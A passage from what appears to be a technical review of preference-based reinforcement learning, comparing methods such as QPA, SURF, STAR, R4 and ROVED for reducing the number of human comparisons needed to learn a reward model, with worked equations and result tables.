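| Maze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 98 | 90 |

In the maze, PB² did better with 16 comparisons than any other method did with 20. But several differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and in the arena PB² did worse with eight comparisons than with six.

All of these methods use neural reward models, yet they made considerable progress with 10 to 20 comparisons. The agent's state was two numbers in the arena and four in the maze, about the size of the problems in the older literature. Deep networks evidently don't need hundreds of comparisons for every task, so the tasks must account for part of the gap between old and new methods.

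Driss and colleagues also tested four movement tasks, allowing 100 comparisons for two of them, 250 for a third and 1,000 for walking on four legs. PB² and QPA performed about equally well when the simulated teacher always chose the better clip, but PB² did better when the teacher answered at random on pairs with similar returns. In the hardest version, "similar" meant a difference of less than 10%, so the teacher would guess between returns of 100 and 92. In that version, PB² reached a return of about 750 on a two-legged walking task with 100 comparisons, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

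On movement tasks, the population helped mainly by avoiding pairs that this teacher was programmed to get wrong. Real people may also find similar clips hard to judge, but such clips probably do more harm with this teacher because it had to pick one of the two, whereas Christiano and colleagues let people mark a tie or skip the question. *SENIOR (2025)* also aims for clips that are easy to compare. It picks pairs that differ in their motion and encourages the agent to explore states that interest the person.

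Driss and colleagues also tested whether the explicit diversity bonus was necessary by removing it and having each of the three agents follow its own reward model from an ensemble. On the movement tasks, this version did about as well as the single-agent QPA, because the reward models were too similar to produce distinct behaviour. In the arena, however, with four to eight comparisons, it did better than QPA, so an ensemble may provide some useful variety when there are very few comparisons.

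PB² reduces the number of human comparisons needed but requires more practice and computation. Each agent takes its own environment steps and trains its own networks, so three agents need roughly three times as much of both as one agent, if each takes the same number of steps. Adding agents doesn't always help. On the two-legged walking task, three or four agents worked best, and a fifth brought no significant benefit, perhaps because each round had only ten questions to share among them.

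Driss and colleagues left out robot-arm tasks because these often need 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, which they think is unrealistic to ask of a person. Reducing the number would be especially valuable on those tasks, but their experiments don't show whether a population of agents could do it.

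## Which recorded clips are worth asking about?

Most deep methods ask about clips whose reward is uncertain. In simulation, picking clips at random from the agent's latest behaviour has worked better. Researchers have found better ways to estimate the reward model's uncertainty, but so far these have improved the model's predictions more clearly than they have improved the agent's behaviour.

### Entropy, disagreement and information gain

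Since 1,000 stored clips make about 500,000 pairs, a program usually scores only a random batch of pairs and asks about the highest-scoring ones.

Entropy sampling scores a pair by how close its predicted answer is to a coin toss. If *p* is the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip, the score is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 bit at *p* = ½. Disagreement sampling uses the variance of *p* across several reward models. The information-gain rule of Bıyık and colleagues also works here, with the reward models taking the place of the possible sets of weights.

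The three rules can rank the same pairs differently. Suppose three reward models predict 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for one pair, and 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for another. Entropy ranks the first pair higher, with 1 bit against 0.72, because its average prediction is one half. Disagreement ranks them equally, since the standard deviation is 0.16 for both. Information gain ranks the second pair higher, with 0.16 bits against 0.08, because one model gives an answer a probability of 1, and the opposite answer from a human would rule that model out.

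Zhou and Biyik tried all three rules with five ways of estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as choosing questions at random with all five. But none of these rules uses information about what the agent is currently doing.

### Questions about the agent's present behaviour

As Akrour objected, disagreement sampling can ask people to compare behaviour the agent will never use, such as two ways of falling over when a simulated walker has already learned to stay upright. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that this mismatch between the questions and the agent's behaviour explains why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random choice.

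They demonstrated the problem by using PEBBLE to train an agent to cross a flat area to a goal, with just eight comparisons of five-step clips. When PEBBLE chose clips by disagreement, or at random from all stored clips, it often picked clips of places the agent no longer visited. The agent learned much better when the clips came from its latest runs. The reward learned from those clips also discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward, which measured only the distance to the goal.

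Hu and colleagues support the idea with a short calculation. Suppose the reward model's average error is at most ε in the situations the current policy visits, and the estimated Q-function is within α of the correct one for that learned reward. Then the average error in the estimated Q-values, compared with the true ones, is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in the Q-values. The formula includes only errors on actions that the policy already takes. To improve, though, the agent also has to estimate the value of actions it doesn't yet take, so the calculation can't show that recent clips are always the best to ask about. Hu and colleagues offer it only as an intuition.

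The QPA method keeps a separate store of the agent's latest trajectories, usually ten, and picks pairs of clips from it at random. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between models. Running the current policy again for every round of questions would match its behaviour more exactly but use extra environment steps.

QPA also changes the agent's training data, drawing half of each batch from the full replay buffer and half from the recent store. Hu and colleagues call this hybrid experience replay. After 500,000 steps on a movement task, the last ten runs make up about 2% of the replay buffer, so an ordinary batch of 1,024 transitions contains about 20 recent ones, while a QPA batch contains at least 512. QPA therefore trains the Q-function more on the behaviour that the person has just judged.

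The researchers built QPA on the code that Lee and colleagues released with B-Pref, changing only about 20 lines. They compared it with PEBBLE and with SURF, a method by Jongjin Park and colleagues that adds guessed answers to the real ones. Both chose clips by disagreement. The table shows average true returns for the movement tasks and success rates for the robot-arm tasks, over five runs with a simulated teacher. The last column shows results for an agent trained on the true reward.

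| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
| Walking on two legs | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walking on two legs | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Running (cheetah) | 60 | 301 | 379 | 529 | 812 |
| Running (cheetah) | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Running (cheetah) | 140 | 499 | 591 | 648 | 812 |
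| Running on four legs | 600 | 167 | 342 | 404 | 660 |
| Running on four legs | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing up | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing up | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

With 60 comparisons, QPA did better on the walking task than PEBBLE did with 150. On four-legged running, it did about as well with 600 as PEBBLE did with 1,000. Its advantage over SURF was smaller, and almost disappeared at 150 comparisons on the walking task. On the door tasks, the differences between QPA and PEBBLE mean very little, because the success rate for unlocking varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. Still, QPA had the highest average of the three in all 15 combinations of task and budget that Hu and colleagues report,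 which is unlikely to be luck.

QPA also cuts each answered pair into many shorter ones for training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of asking about recent clips. Hu and colleagues ran other tests that come closer. Adding recent clips alone to PEBBLE improved performance considerably on three movement tasks, and drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from the whole replay buffer made performance worse. Adding hybrid replay to recent clips helped further, while cutting up the clips helped on most tasks.

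A store of recent clips can also be too small. With very few trajectories, the two clips in a pair tend to look alike, so comparing them yields less information. With 50 trajectories, however, QPA lost its advantage on four-legged running, presumably because many of the clips were out of date. The population method *PB²* also draws its clips from recent trajectories, but from three different agents, which adds variety without older clips.

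Recent clips are useful only if the agent keeps trying new things, because a stuck agent's latest runs all come from the place where it is stuck. QPA trains its agent with soft actor-critic, which rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. QPA performed worse when Hu and colleagues removed this reward. In the maze described earlier, QPA still favoured the wrong area after 20 comparisons.

Hu and colleagues ran one small test with real people. Two people answered 100 comparisons for the running task, and QPA again learned better than PEBBLE.

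### Likelihood and resets

A clip's age is only a rough guide to whether it still represents the agent's behaviour, because a policy may change sharply in a few runs or hardly change in 50. PoLiCER, a method from Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), instead selects clips by their likelihood under the current policy (*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

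In its simplest form, the likelihood of a clip is the product of the probabilities that the current policy gives to the clip's actions:

$$L(\sigma)=\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

If the policy gives each of three actions a probability of 0.5, the likelihood is 0.125. If each probability is 0.1, the likelihood is 0.001. An old clip can still score highly if the agent would do the same thing today. However, this simple version only measures whether the agent would take those actions in those states, not whether it still reaches those states. For example, a walker that no longer falls over may have kept the same way of getting up off the floor, so old clips of it getting up could still score highly.

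Heo and colleagues also warn that asking only about current behaviour can make the guidance too local and cause the reward model to overfit to the early answers. The agent then overestimates how good some behaviour is.

PoLiCER resets the reward model and its Q-function at certain points in training, using the Q-function's outputs to decide when. Resetting the reward model alone would leave the old overestimates in the Q-function. A reset requires no new comparisons because the program can train a new network on the answers it has already stored. However, the agent may perform worse until the new networks catch up.

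Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on a range of movement and robot-arm tasks. That result reflects the selection rule and the resets together, so it doesn't show how many comparisons either would save alone. The diagnosis fits a weakness in QPA, which has only one reward model and so can't detect overfitting by comparing it with a second.

In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward models are reliable on behaviour like that in their stored comparisons, but less reliable on unfamiliar behaviour. Errors matter most for behaviour slightly different from what the agent does now, because the next policy update will probably move the agent towards it. Their method therefore makes the agent explore nearby behaviour that the stored comparisons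 cover poorly, and selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories for people to compare. They report that it used both human feedback and environment samples more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

In choosing unfamiliar clips, Zhu and colleagues look for behaviour that the agent might adopt next, whereas a replay buffer also contains a lot of behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Their approach therefore does not necessarily conflict with the finding that QPA performed worse when some of its questions came from the whole buffer.

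### Tracking uncertainty in a smaller space

Disagreement sampling may also have disappointed because three networks give a poor estimate of uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik try to improve the estimate by following only 200 directions in which the reward model's weights can change. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works as follows:

1. The program trains a reward network on eight answers and saves 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
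2. It uses the snapshots to find 200 main directions of change. Any point in this smaller space gives a full set of weights through $\theta=Az+\theta_*$, where *z* is a list of 200 numbers, *A* holds the directions, and $\theta_*$ is the final snapshot.
3. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the estimates of the 200 numbers and their uncertainties. Engineers use the same technique to track moving objects from noisy measurements.
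4. The program draws 100 plausible reward networks from these estimates and asks about the pair with the highest information gain.

The third step is easiest to follow with a single number *z*. Write μ for its estimated value, Σ for its variance, *P* for the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip, *H* for how steeply *P* changes with *z*, and *V* for the assumed noise in the answers. If *y* is 1 when the person prefers the first clip and 0 otherwise, the update is

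$$K=\frac{\Sigma H}{H^2\Sigma+V},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+K(y-P),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow(1-KH)\Sigma$$

If Σ = *V* = 0.07, the values Zhou and Biyik used, and *H* = 1, then *K* is 0.5. If the prediction was 0.5 and the person prefers the first clip, the estimate rises by 0.25 and the variance halves. When the prediction is close to 0 or 1, *H* is close to zero, so the answer barely changes the estimate or its variance, even if it contradicts the prediction. This protects the reward model from accidental wrong answers, but confident wrong predictions are also slow to correct.

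The filter needs only the newest answer for each update, while an ensemble has to retrain on all the answers so far. PreferenceEKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 collections of recorded behaviour. After the first eight questions, the program asked 60 more, choosing from 150,000 pairs of clips. A simulated teacher answered the questions and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. Zhou and Biyik measured how well each reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other questions, averaged over the course of learning.

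By this measure, choosing questions by information gain improved the ensemble's score by 0.12 compared with random questions. It improved PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01, which could be chance (*p* = 0.077). When both methods chose their questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher, so with random questions it would still have beaten the ensemble with chosen questions by about 0.04. Most of its advantage therefore comes from how it learns from each answer, which is surprising because it was designed to choose questions.

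A poor estimate of uncertainty doesn't explain this. On the one task where Zhou and Biyik checked, PreferenceEKF's predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely than those of the other four methods. A model that learns so much from a random question may have less to gain from a carefully chosen one.

The better predictions made little difference to behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on the recordings, all the methods produced policies that performed similarly, matching or falling slightly below those trained on the true reward. Hu and colleagues would predict this result, but it supports their argument only weakly, because the recordings were fixed and no policy was changing while the questions were chosen. Some recordings also contained expert behaviour, which may allow an agent to do well with a mediocre reward model.

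### Uncertainty in the last layer

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) estimates uncertainty only for the weights in the reward model's last layer, about 512 in the language-model experiment. It uses the Laplace approximation, which estimates a weight's uncertainty from the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises when the weight moves away from its best value. If the curvature is 100, the weight's variance is 1/100 and its standard deviation is 0.1. If the curvature is 1, the standard deviation is 1, so the answers determine that weight much less precisely.

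For each question, the program draws a plausible reward function and finds the candidate that it scores highest. It then picks a rival for that candidate. One rule favours rivals likely to be good, and the other favours the rival for which the outcome is most uncertain. A setting α mixes the two standardised scores:

$$J_\alpha=\alpha\,S_{\text{strong}}+(1-\alpha)\,S_{\text{uncertain}}$$

With α = 1 only the strength of the rival counts, and with α = 0 only the uncertainty counts.

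Cercola and colleagues tested this on a language model with 70 million weights. The current model generated the candidate replies, and a larger reward model compared them in place of people. After 1,400 comparisons, a reward model trained on random pairs predicted 56.1% of the test answers correctly. Their method scored between 57.7% and 59.7% across five values of α, with almost no difference between α = 0 and α = 1. After 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 63.5% with α = 1, 58.7% with α = 0 and 54.9% with random pairs.

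Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploration matters less once the reward model has learned from more answers. But the larger experiment was a single run, and the random baseline scored lower with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, so noise may explain part of the pattern. The accuracies are also low, given that guessing would score 50%. The researchers didn't test whether the language model's replies improved.

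A simpler test did measure the final outcome. The program had to find the lowest point of a mathematical function with a narrow, curved valley by comparing points in pairs. Over 38 runs with different values of α, it needed the fewest comparisons at α = 0.5. Questions about promising points and about uncertain ones both helped, at least on a two-dimensional problem with no sequence of actions to learn.

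### An experiment that would separate the two ideas

Recent clips are often uncertain ones too. When the agent changes its behaviour, its latest runs contain things that the reward model has never seen, so QPA may succeed partly because it asks about unfamiliar behaviour. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the age of the clips and the selection rule independently:

| | Chosen at random | Chosen by uncertainty |
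|---|---|---|
| **All stored clips** | PEBBLE with random questions | PEBBLE with disagreement |
| **Recent clips only** | QPA | The missing comparison |

Each version would need the same learning algorithm and feedback budget, and the comparison would have to measure the agent's true return. Hu and colleagues ran the first three versions on their navigation task, and recent clips gave the best results. They did not report comparing random and uncertainty-based selection within the recent clips. They also tested drawing 20% or 50% of questions from the whole buffer, which varied the age of the clips but didn't select for uncertainty.

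Two other experiments are relevant to the missing comparison. Christiano and colleagues trained their agents only on fresh experience, which Hu and colleagues say avoids the mismatch. Disagreement sampling still did worse than random choice on some tasks, so out-of-date clips can't fully explain its failures. In the language experiment, Cercola and colleagues chose among replies from the current model and did better than with random pairs, but they measured only the reward model's accuracy.

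Current evidence favours asking about recent clips when an agent is still improving and the feedback budget is small. The evidence is weaker for an agent that is stuck, because the useful question may be about something it has never done. Some methods try to handle both situations. Agnihotri and colleagues choose questions that help find the best policy, and *UBP2* scores candidate trajectories using uncertainty about the reward, the environment and future returns together. A direct test could apply PreferenceEKF's uncertainty estimate to QPA's store of recent clips, since the filter is fast enough to update while the agent practises.

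## Can each answer be made to teach more?

Choosing better questions has saved fewer answers than researchers hoped, so some methods try to learn more from each answer instead. PEBBLE relabels the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes so that the agent can reuse it, and several newer methods reuse the answers in a similar way. Others add knowledge from outside the task, such as rewards from related tasks or a model trained on captioned pictures. Outside knowledge has produced the largest reported savings, up to twenty times fewer comparisons, but it can hinder the agent when the person wants something unusual.

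### Guessed answers and cropped clips

The replay buffer holds far more pairs of clips than a person could compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) fills in some of the missing answers with the reward model's own predictions. For each unanswered pair, the program takes the answer with the higher predicted probability and keeps it as a "pseudo-label" only if that probability exceeds 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. The reward model then trains on the real answers and the pseudo-labels together.

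A guess that passes the threshold changes the model very little by itself, because training on it widens the gap between the two clips with a strength of at most 0.01. SURF increases the effect by cropping the clips first. It takes a random stretch of the same length from each clip and keeps the answer for the full pair. Suppose the full clips differ by 5 in total predicted reward, but the cropped ones differ by only 1. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.73 for the cropped pair, so training widens the gap with a strength of 0.27.

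SURF crops the compared clips in the same way. Park and colleagues reason that someone who prefers one clip to another would probably still do so if both were slightly shifted or shortened. This assumption is plausible for walking, where every second looks much like the next, but riskier for a backflip, because a crop might remove the landing that decided the answer.

Park and colleagues report that SURF succeeds about 100% of the time on a difficult robot-arm task with a few hundred simulated answers, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE. Other teams have found smaller gains or none. Hu and colleagues found that SURF did better than PEBBLE at two-legged walking but worse on both door tasks. Bai and colleagues measured SURF's normalised scores at 0.55 on movement tasks and 0.31 on robot-arm tasks, both below PEBBLE's. QPA also cuts up answered clips, and this helped on most tasks, which gives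 cropping some independent support.

The guesses contain no new information about the person. They can make the reward model more consistent, but they can also reinforce its mistakes. If the person's early comparisons were all between slow walkers, and they always chose the faster one, the model might confidently predict that faster is always better. It would then produce hundreds of guesses favouring the faster walker, even at speeds where the person would prefer the slower one.

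### Better use of the same answers

Meta-Reward-Net, which Runze Liu and colleagues published in 2022, also checks the reward model through the Q-function. An ordinary reward model only has to give the preferred clip a higher total reward. Meta-Reward-Net first updates the Q-function using the current rewards, then tests whether the updated Q-function also predicts the person's answers. If it doesn't, the program works backwards through the update to find how the rewards should change. Each answer therefore also corrects errors that would otherwise build up in the Q-function.

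One weakness is that a Q-value includes what happens after the clip ends, which the person never saw. The check works best when a good clip usually leads to more good behaviour.

Bai and colleagues tested Meta-Reward-Net with the budgets described earlier, 100 to 4,000 simulated answers. It scored 0.78 on movement tasks and 0.61 on robot-arm tasks, better than PEBBLE on both but below their own method, STAR. STAR makes two changes to PEBBLE, one to the reward model and one to the policy.

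The change to the reward model addresses a flaw in the usual loss. If a person prefers the first clip, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' total rewards grows, so training keeps widening the gap. In STAR's experiments, each step's reward lies between −1 and 1 and each clip has 50 steps, so a single answer could push the gap to 100. With only 100 answers, a flexible network can widen the gap for nearly all of them without learning what the person likes.

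STAR replaces the target probability of 1 with 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest when the gap is

$$R_1-R_2=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.05, the value Bai and colleagues list for their experiments, the best gap is 2.9, or about 0.06 per step. If the predicted probability rises to 0.99, training narrows the gap with a strength of 0.04. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers never narrowed the gap this way, because a larger gap still lowered the loss slightly.

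A fixed gap can't be right for every pair. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, gaps of 2.9 for the first two pairs would imply a gap of 5.9 for the third. Fitting all three equally gives gaps of about 2.3 between neighbours and 4.6 between A and C. This preserves the order, but the target doesn't distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. Bai and colleagues found that even ε = 0.01 helped noticeably and that very large values introduced bias. Tasks with fewer answers benefited from larger values, as one would expect if the main problem is overfitting.

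STAR's other change concerns the Q-function, which can overestimate actions the agent has never tried. Suppose the replay buffer contains two actions worth 2 and 4 in some situation, and the Q-function wrongly gives an untried action a value of 9. The policy will favour the untried action, and the error will spread to the values of earlier steps. STAR trains a second, conservative Q-function whose estimates of future reward use only recorded actions. STAR then turns those values into a reference policy, in which the actions worth 2 and 4 get probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, and penalises the agent's policy for moving away from it.

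Bai and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the conservative values never exceed the correct values for the learned reward, and equal them once the agent has tried everything. Because the proof takes the learned reward as given, it can't protect the agent from a reward model that overrates something the agent has done. On the running task, STAR overestimated returns by 7%, compared with 25% for Meta-Reward-Net and 32% for SURF.

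An ablation shows how much each change contributed. The figures are average returns for running and success rates for the other two tasks.

| Task | Comparisons | Neither change | Reward change only | Policy change only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (cheetah) | 100 | 492 | 580 | 609 | 714 |
| Opening a window | 100 | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 4,000 | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

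The policy change helped more than the reward change on all three tasks, although it doesn't alter how the program learns from answers. Deep methods may therefore need some of their answers only to compensate for unreliable reinforcement learning.

The success rates of 65% and 81% are hard to reconcile with STAR's average score of 1.00 on the robot-arm tasks. Both could be right if the agent trained on the true reward also fell well short of 100%, or if the ablation results came from a different point in training. The paper's claim of a 29.7% improvement on recorded behaviour is also hard to match to its results. In those tests, with human answers, STAR was 3% to 5% ahead of the next best preference method on mazes and movement tasks, and about 3% behind the best on robot-arm tasks. Bai and colleagues also taught new movements such as prowling with 50 human answers per movement, but these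 have no true reward to score them by.

STAR uses no substitute for human answers. It assumes that no answer justifies an enormous difference in reward, and that the agent should stay close to what it has already tried. Staying close may slow the agent down if the wanted behaviour is rare in the recordings, and exploration then has to make up for it.

### Ratings in place of comparisons

A richer answer could teach more than any reprocessing of a yes-or-no answer. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a person watches two clips for each comparison, so 700 comparisons involve 1,400 clips, twice as many as 700 ratings. This difference depends on how the program asks its questions. In APRIL, the teacher compared each new trajectory with the best one so far, so each question needed only one new trajectory.

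Their method, R4, learns from the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each rating class, adds up the predicted rewards, and ranks the clips by their totals. It then compares each clip's rank $\hat R$ with its rating *c*:

$$\text{loss}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat R(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\big)^2$$

Suppose a person rates three clips 1, 2 and 0, where 2 is best, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. It falls to zero once the model ranks the first clip above the third.

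Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a small change in the rewards usually leaves the loss unchanged, and the network has no gradient to learn from. R4 uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually with the rewards. For totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while one setting of the soft version gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

An older rating method, by Devin White and colleagues, assigns each class a range of returns and pulls every clip in the class towards the middle of that range. R4 doesn't need ranges and allows two clips rated "good" to have quite different returns. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, without rating errors, the rewards that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that put clips from different classes in the right order. When ratings are noisy, R4 fits the average rating, so it can still recover the order if better clips get higher ratings on average.

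They tested R4 against three comparison-based methods, using a simulated teacher and counting one rating as one comparison. The table shows average true returns over the last 100 episodes.

| Task | R4 | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 737 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Standing on two legs | 594 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Running (cheetah) | 748 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Walking on four legs | 501 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
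| Running on four legs | 451 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid standing up | 537 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 had the highest return on every task, though its simulated teacher judged half as many clips. But the teacher also gave much more information per answer. It sorted early clips into as many as 17 classes, so a rating could carry up to 4.1 bits, while a choice between two clips carries at most 1. On some tasks, the lowest classes separated returns of 0 to 5 from returns of 5 to 10, on a scale that ran to 1,000. A person probably couldn't make such fine distinctions between agents that can barely move.

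The scores for the other methods also call for caution. Hu and colleagues found that QPA did much better than PEBBLE at running on four legs, but in this table QPA did much worse. The tests weren't identical, but the reversal shows how much a method's ranking can depend on who runs the experiment.

Ratings alone don't explain the advantage. White and colleagues' rating-based method scored 438 and 467 on the two four-legged tasks, about as well as R4, but only 77 at two-legged walking and 5 on the humanoid task. R4 also collects more ratings early in training and mixes clips with high and low predicted returns. Removing either feature made little difference, and on two of three tasks R4 did about as well with neither.

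In a study with eight people, each reward model learned from 100 human ratings of recorded behaviour. R4 reached an average return of 1,410 on a hopping task, compared with 724 for the older rating method. Participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put just one clip in a class. They reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. However, they made no comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings save human time. The whole session, including instructions and surveys, took about an hour, so someone who rated all 274 clips for both tasks would have had at most 13 seconds per clip. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of much shorter clips.

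Unlike comparisons, ratings also require the person to use a scale consistently as the agent improves. R4 lets people add rating classes as they go, and its simulated teacher merges the lowest ones once the agent improves. If a person's standards shift in some other way, old and new ratings may conflict.

### Starting from other tasks

Much of what a deep reward model has to learn isn't specific to one person or task. A robot that opens drawers, doors and windows has to reach for a handle in each case. Hejna and Sadigh therefore train the reward model on old tasks first, so that it needs new answers only to learn what is different.

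They use a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that need only a little adjustment for each task. If $D_i$ contains the answers for old task *i* and ψ the weights of the reward model, it minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one training step on that task, so the method scores a starting point by the weights that one step produces.

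Suppose the model has one weight, whose best value is 2 for one old task and 6 for another, and each step halves the distance to the best value. The method picks the starting weight that gives the smallest total squared error after one step, which is 4. One step from there reaches 3 for the first task and 5 for the second, so both are off by 1. Starting from 2 would be exactly right for the first task but off by 2 for the second. If the best weight for a new task is 5, one step from 4 reaches 4.5. If it is −6, one step from 4 reaches only −1, while a step from 0 would have reached −3.

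After each round of questions, the program resets the reward model to its starting weights and refits it to all the answers so far. Otherwise, the model would drift from the starting weights that make learning fast. A version without this reset usually did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

Hejna and Sadigh trained on ten old robot-arm tasks and tested on six new ones, with a simulated teacher and one-twentieth of PEBBLE's largest budgets. Their agent succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the new tasks, and it matched an agent trained on the true reward on all but button-pressing. PEBBLE learned nothing useful with so few answers. For the hardest tasks, one-twentieth of a 50,000-answer budget would still be 2,500 answers. Hejna and Sadigh think it is reasonable to ask a person for about a hundred answers, but not thousands.

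Answers about old tasks replace the missing human answers, but they aren't counted in the budget. In these experiments, a program generated them from known reward functions. If nobody has a reward function for an old task but an agent has already learned it, the program can instead generate answers by assuming that the agent's behaviour suits that task better than behaviour from other tasks does. Somebody still has to solve the first ten tasks, so the approach makes most sense for a robot that will learn many more.

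Experiments with real people showed both the benefit and the danger of pre-training. When people taught the robot to close a window, PEBBLE failed completely, while the pre-trained model did well. People also found the pre-trained model's questions easier, probably because the agent soon began to handle objects, which made its clips easier to tell apart. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made real progress on that task from human answers. But the pre-trained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, which the task didn't require. Hejna and Sadigh think the earlier tasks constrained the model too much, and they expect training from scratch to work better for a very unusual task.

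They also tested the method on a physical arm, using policies trained in simulation. When reaching for unseen goals, the arm stopped an average of 6 cm away, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. This shows that the learned behaviour transferred to a real robot, but not that a person could train the robot directly with so few answers.

Another approach adapts the policy itself. In *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) train an agent on related tasks, then use comparisons to work out what a new task requires. They choose questions for information gain while allowing for wrong answers, and report large improvements in feedback efficiency and error tolerance. Hejna and Sadigh suspect that adapting a policy usually takes more answers than adapting a reward model, because reinforcement learning is harder than fitting a reward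 to labelled examples.

### Vision-language models and the easy questions

A vision-language embedding model turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, with a picture's list close to those of sentences that describe it. A program can therefore score a robot's progress by how closely each video frame matches a phrase such as "open the door". These scores are too rough to train a robot arm by themselves. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use them to answer most of the comparisons and send the rest to a more reliable source, called an oracle, which can be a person or a much larger model.

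Their method, ROVED, works as follows:

1. The program adds up the scores of the frames in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total.
2. It checks this answer against the reward model. If the reward model gives the answer a probability of *P*, the mismatch is −ln *P*.
3. If the mismatch is below a lower threshold, which changes during training, the program accepts the answer. If the mismatch is above 6.9, meaning that *P* is less than 0.001, it reverses the answer. It sends pairs between the two thresholds to the oracle, up to 32 for every 128 pairs.
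4. The reward model trains on all these answers. The oracle's answers also adjust two small networks added to the embedding model, which learn at the same time to predict the action that led from one picture to the next.

That last exercise makes the embeddings reflect how the robot's actions change what it sees. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds similar knowledge into the reward model.

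The filter finds pairs on which the two models disagree strongly, not necessarily pairs that neither can judge. For example, if the lower threshold were 2 and the reward model rated both items in a pair equally, *P* would be 0.5 and the mismatch 0.69, so the program would accept the embedding model's answer without asking anyone. The filter would also miss any mistake that both models make, and such mistakes are likely because the reward model learns mostly from the embedding model's answers.

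On eight robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched or exceeded PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers. The reduction was about 50% on most tasks, 67% for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% for opening a drawer. Ghosh and colleagues then took an embedding model adapted to one task, such as opening doors, and reused it for a related one, such as opening drawers. This reduced the number of oracle answers by at least 75%, and in the best case from 25,000 to 2,500. At three to five seconds each, 2,500 answers would still take a person two to three and a half hours. Ghosh and colleagues report no experiment in which people gave the answers.

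ROVED was tested with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, as the oracle. It did at least as well with 10,000 of Gemini's answers as an earlier method did with 20,000. At about five seconds per answer, needing 10,000 fewer saves roughly 14 hours, plus the fees for those answers. With such an oracle, a person only has to describe the task and makes no comparisons.

Human or oracle answers still matter because the embedding model becomes less reliable as the robot improves. When the researchers stopped the embedding model from learning from the oracle, the agent's success rate rose at first and then fell. The same happened when they removed the action-prediction task. Asking the oracle about random pairs worked reasonably well, but not as well as using the filter.

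Ghosh and colleagues tested doors, drawers, windows, a button and an object to sweep, all easy to describe in a few words. A person who wants the drawer opened in a particular way may struggle to describe it in a phrase, and the embedding model may have seen few pictures like it. In a run with 30,000 training answers, the person gives 2,500 and the embedding model supplies the other 27,500. If its answers consistently favor the usual way of opening a drawer, the person's answers, only 8% of the total, have to correct for that as well as teach the reward model.

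## Does a learned model of the environment reduce the number of questions?

A learned model of the environment lets an agent find new behaviour with less practice each time its reward estimate changes. It is less certain whether the model also reduces the number of questions, because most experiments gave every method the same number of answers. The clearest saving was about tenfold on one walking task, and it came from a method that uses the model only to give the reward network better features, not to plan.

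### Why old experience stays useful
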